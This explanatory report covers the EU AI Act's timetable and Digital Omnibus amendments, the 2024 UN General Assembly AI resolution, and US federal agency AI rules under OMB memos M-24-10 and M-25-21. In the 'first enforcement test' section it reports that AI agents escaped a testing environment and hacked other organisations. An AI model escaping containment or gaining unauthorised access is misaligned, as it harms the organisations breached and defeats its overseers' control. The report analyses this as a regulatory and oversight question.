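Kroet's *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* quotes the response of Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope. She said that the EU had produced only 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) and that private investment in AI was about 14 times higher in the United States. She wanted European companies to be able to grow "without getting tangled up in red tape".

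The gap in those figures existed before any of the Act applied, so the Act cannot have caused it. Foreign companies must meet the same rules to sell in the EU, and the Act gives small firms access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision. Compliance costs could still widen the gap, because a large American company can spread them over more customers. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the law but thought it should have protected consumers more, and urged governments to give the regulators enough resources.

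The dispute over police use of biometrics is about how narrow the exceptions are. Police can use live facial recognition for purposes such as finding a particular missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They need prior authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, and must limit the search in time and area. Searching recorded footage afterwards is classed as high-risk and requires judicial authorisation and a link to a criminal offence.

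Supporters can reply that the Act sets a minimum, since member states may pass stricter laws and live recognition remains illegal in any country that has not passed a law allowing it. Breyer's objection still has force, because once a police force has bought the cameras and software for the permitted searches, only the authorisation process prevents wider use, and the quality of that process will vary among 27 countries.

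The Act has lighter rules for open models. A maker that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence does not have to prepare documentation for the authorities or other companies, or appoint an EU representative. Gladstone's objection to open release applies here too, but the exemption does not cover models that the maker charges for, and it ends when a model is classed as having systemic risk. Makers of exempt models must still respect copyright and publish a training summary. Since no authority can recall published weights, the safety of a powerful open model depends almost entirely on testing before release.

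The EU's compute threshold is open to the same criticism as Biden's, that it can miss dangerous small models and catch large ones no longer at the frontier. The Act allows for both problems by letting the Commission designate smaller models and letting makers contest the presumption. The Commission must also update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has the original 10^25. An outdated threshold does less harm here than in a ban like the one in Gladstone's example, because a company above it has to do more testing and reporting but can still release its model.

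### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

According to Parliament's press release, companies had six months to stop banned practices, 12 months to meet the rules for general-purpose models, and 36 months to meet those for high-risk systems. But the Act allowed 36 months only for high-risk systems in regulated products, and 24 months for those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | What happened |
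|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | On time |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | On time for new models; those already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to fine those makers | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
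| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. Companies were supposed to rely on the standards to spell out, for example, what adequate accuracy or human oversight means. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

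The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, acknowledges that the delays had made compliance a "heavier than expected" burden. This supports part of the industry's complaint, but the regulation attributes the burden to late preparation rather than to the high-risk requirements themselves.

The delay also gives companies more time to launch high-risk systems that may stay outside the rules for years. A company that puts such a system on the market before the new date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The company in the hiring example could launch its ranking tool in November 2027 and leave it unchanged.

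National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output. The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to inspect companies and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues.

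One amendment made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for the purpose, as well as other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A company that sells a general image generator therefore has to install safeguards, but does not automatically break the law when one user gets around them.

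### The first enforcement test

The AI Office began using its new powers within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies.

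On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Both companies could be fined up to 3% of annual turnover.

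The Commission may not have jurisdiction. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead that the escapes show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

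The Act gives that reading some support, because makers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the duty covers only general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and that definition contains the research exclusion. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a product to others. If the lawyers are right, a lab could test a dangerous model connected to the internet for months before any of the four duties for systemic risk applied.

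## The UN resolution and the rules for US federal agencies (21 and 28 March)

Eight days after the European Parliament's vote, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI that American diplomats had drafted. A week later OMB, the White House budget office, told federal agencies how to manage their own AI.

### Drafting the resolution

The UN General Assembly's draft resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is dated 11 March and lists 55 sponsors, not including China. By 21 March, when the Assembly adopted it without a vote, China had joined and the resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors. The American representative told the Assembly that her country had worked on the text with more than 120 others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence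 towards Global Good*.

IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, gives the adoption date as 11 March, but that is the date of the draft. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* calls the adoption unanimous, but the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which only means that no state asked for one. A government with doubts can stay silent, and nobody records how it would have voted.

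UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* also presented the resolution as a first. It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI in general, though the Assembly had passed one on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had already reached a global agreement on civilian AI in November 2021, when they adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. The American draft mentions that recommendation in its preamble.

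### What the Assembly agreed

The Assembly limited the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain". Its strongest clause calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. The clause does not name any such systems, whereas the EU's AI Act lists the practices it bans, such as social scoring. A government that tracks dissidents with facial recognition could therefore support the resolution and still claim that its system was lawful.

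Much of the text is about development. The Assembly resolved to close the "digital divides" between and within countries, and called on governments to help developing countries obtain skills, data, computing resources and funding, but did not specify an amount of money. It also asked for transfers of technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to share its technology unwillingly.

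The Assembly encouraged governments to support labels or watermarks for AI-generated content, and ways for users to report flaws and misuse. It also wanted people to receive notice and an explanation when AI affects a decision about them, along with human oversight and a means of redress. A week later, OMB required federal agencies to adopt similar measures.

The resolution mentions "accidents" and malicious actors but, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, does not mention loss of control. It sets no deadlines, places no duties on frontier labs, and creates no body to check what governments do.

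### The UN process after March 2024

States face no penalty for ignoring the resolution, but its defenders can point to the UN agreements on AI that followed. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. In September governments agreed the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. The Assembly set up both in August 2025, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*.

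However, the UN had started much of this work before the American resolution. Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre, traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. That body had already issued an interim report in December 2023, and the March resolution refers to it and to the planned compact. The resolution therefore probably did not cause the later steps, but it showed that the United States and China could support the same text. Each backed the other's resolution within four months.

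That cooperation ended under President Donald Trump. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel's mandate was an overreach, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, the United Nations reported. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote.

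The panel presented its first report, written in three months, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism at the two-day meeting, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In September the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observed that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, which safeguards were necessary and who should set them. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

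### The scope of M-24-10

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covers AI that agencies build, buy or use, however simple, but not software that only follows rules written by people. It applies to almost every federal agency, including independent regulators, which Biden's Executive Order 14110 had left out of its definition of an agency.

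The main exclusion is for AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies' other uses of AI are also exempt from the minimum safeguards and the public inventory. The Defense Department must apply the safeguards outside national security systems, but it publishes totals instead of listing each use.

Every agency had 60 days, until 27 May 2024, to name a Chief AI Officer to promote AI within the agency and manage its risks. Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and, from 2024, mark those that affected rights or safety. By 1 December 2024 they had to apply minimum practices to those uses or stop using the AI.

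A use is rights-impacting if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to vital services. Safety-impacting AI can significantly affect things like human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB also listed dozens of purposes, from controlling electrical grids to screening job applicants, and presumed that AI used for them fell into one of the two categories. Only the Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment.

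### The minimum practices

For AI that affects either rights or safety, an agency must:

1. assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data, and not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks;
2. test it in conditions close to real use;
3. have the assessment and test results reviewed by someone who did not help develop it;
4. monitor its performance and its effects on rights and safety;
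5. review the risks at least once a year and repeat the tests;
6. reduce new risks, and stop using the AI if they remain unacceptable;
7. train its operators, including against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence;
8. identify decisions that need additional human oversight;
9. describe the AI in plain language in the inventory and notify the people it is likely to affect.

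Rights-impacting AI needs six more safeguards. The agency must:

1. check whether the AI works less well for some demographic groups, and correct harmful disparities;
2. consult the communities it affects and take account of their views;
3. keep monitoring it for discrimination;
4. tell people when its use leads to a decision against them;
5. give them a timely human review, where practicable;
6. let them choose a human alternative, where practicable.

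An agency that could not comply in time could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. Alternatively, its Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for a particular system, but only if the officer found in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

A waiver has no fixed end date, although the officer must recertify it every year. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days but does not need its approval. The official responsible for promoting AI can therefore excuse an AI use from a safeguard, and the main outside check is public disclosure. Alder (2024) reported that OMB weakened this check in August 2024 by removing the draft's details of what agencies had to disclose about waivers. Agencies still had to publish a summary and a justification.

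### Flagging a benefit claim as fraudulent

An agency that uses AI to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent would have to follow all fifteen practices by default, because OMB's list of rights-impacting purposes includes detecting fraud against government services.

Before launch, the agency examines the training data, because records of past investigations may contain too many cases from neighbourhoods that investigators used to focus on. It then tests the tool on realistic claims. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the tool flags 90% of those and 2% of the honest ones, it will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 1,980 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. The agency has to judge whether the benefits still outweigh the harm, and an independent reviewer has to check the evidence.

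The agency must also compare results between groups. If the tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in one ethnic group and 1% in another, the agency has to correct any harmful bias. If it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the tool for decisions. It does not have to consult the people under investigation, but it should consider asking civil society groups or academics about the tool's effects.

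Investigators need training so that they do not treat a flag as proof. If using the tool leads the agency to deny a claim, the agency must tell the claimant, explain how to contact it and describe any right of appeal. It can delay this notice during an active criminal investigation. Where practicable, a person must then reconsider the case, which the agency can do through its existing appeals process.

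The claimant cannot opt out of the check. OMB exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, and an opt-out here would let people who file false claims avoid detection. If the agency also used the tool to calculate how much to pay each claimant, the exemption would not cover that.

### What agencies did under M-24-10

By mid-December 2024, 37 agencies had reported 1,757 uses of AI, including 227 that were rights- or safety-impacting, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). The previous year's list had 710 uses. Late submissions raised the 2024 total to 2,133, including 351 that were rights- or safety-impacting, according to OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

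Few of the riskiest uses met every requirement on time. Of the original 227, 206 received extensions, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). But *AI in Action* (2024) reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the 227 and independent evaluations for more than 70%, so many of the systems with extensions had some safeguards in place.

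Gizmodo's *Federal agencies lack critical information about some of their riskiest AI systems* reported that commercial vendors had built more than half of the 227 systems without the agencies' own developers. M-24-10 allowed an agency without access to a vendor's code or data to test the product by querying it and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data. Such tests can reveal errors, but the cause is harder to find without the code or data.

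### The 2025 replacement

On 3 April 2025, eight months before the longest extensions would have ended, OMB replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to favour American products. It keeps the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that fails to comply. It reduces the minimum practices to seven, partly by merging some of them.

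| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| When a listed use is presumed risky | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Chief AI Officer, who reports to OMB | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
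| Discrimination | Separate testing and monitoring | Part of the impact assessment and general monitoring |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Required where practicable | Dropped, except in pilots where possible |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
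| Waivers | Allowed | Kept |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much of the earlier policy survived. That is fair for internal procedures such as testing and oversight, but people affected by a decision lost more. In the fraud example, the agency would still have to test the tool and offer an appeal when appropriate. But M-25-21 would not require it to tell claimants that AI had contributed to the decision, so some might not know to challenge the AI's role.

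The changed presumption also makes it easier for an agency to leave a system out. M-24-10 presumed a listed use was risky if the AI significantly influenced the outcome, whereas M-25-21 lets the agency first ask whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision.

### Compliance in 2026

The 2025 inventory of federal AI uses has 3,611 entries. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 105% from an early count of 1,757 for 2024. The increase is 69% from the final count of 2,133. Some of the increase reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

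The number of high-impact uses rose to roughly 430 in 2025, from 351 rights- and safety-impacting uses a year earlier, but their share of the list fell from about 16% to 12%. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not", often because they did not consider the AI a principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system is a principal basis when it informs a human. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

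The results at the April 2026 deadline were mixed, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment.
- The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
- NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use.
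- The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updates.

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought waivers might become more common and were worth watching. So far, reclassifying a tool has been the easier way to avoid the minimum practices, because it removes all of them at once.

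Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the entries on its safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", which can exempt a system from the practices, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The agency also disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running for a year. The inventory let outsiders see these changes, but it rarely gives them enough detail to judge a system. Most descriptions are a single sentence, and there is generally no public consultation, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*.

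In August the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most AI used in recruitment, including tools that help evaluate applicants, is not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (Alder, 2026), the office argues that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning provides a separate justification for the decision. Anex-Ries replied that a tool's summaries and recommendations can still strongly affect who gets the job. Under the EU's AI Act, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override it.

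The American approach depends on officials having time to do that review. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.
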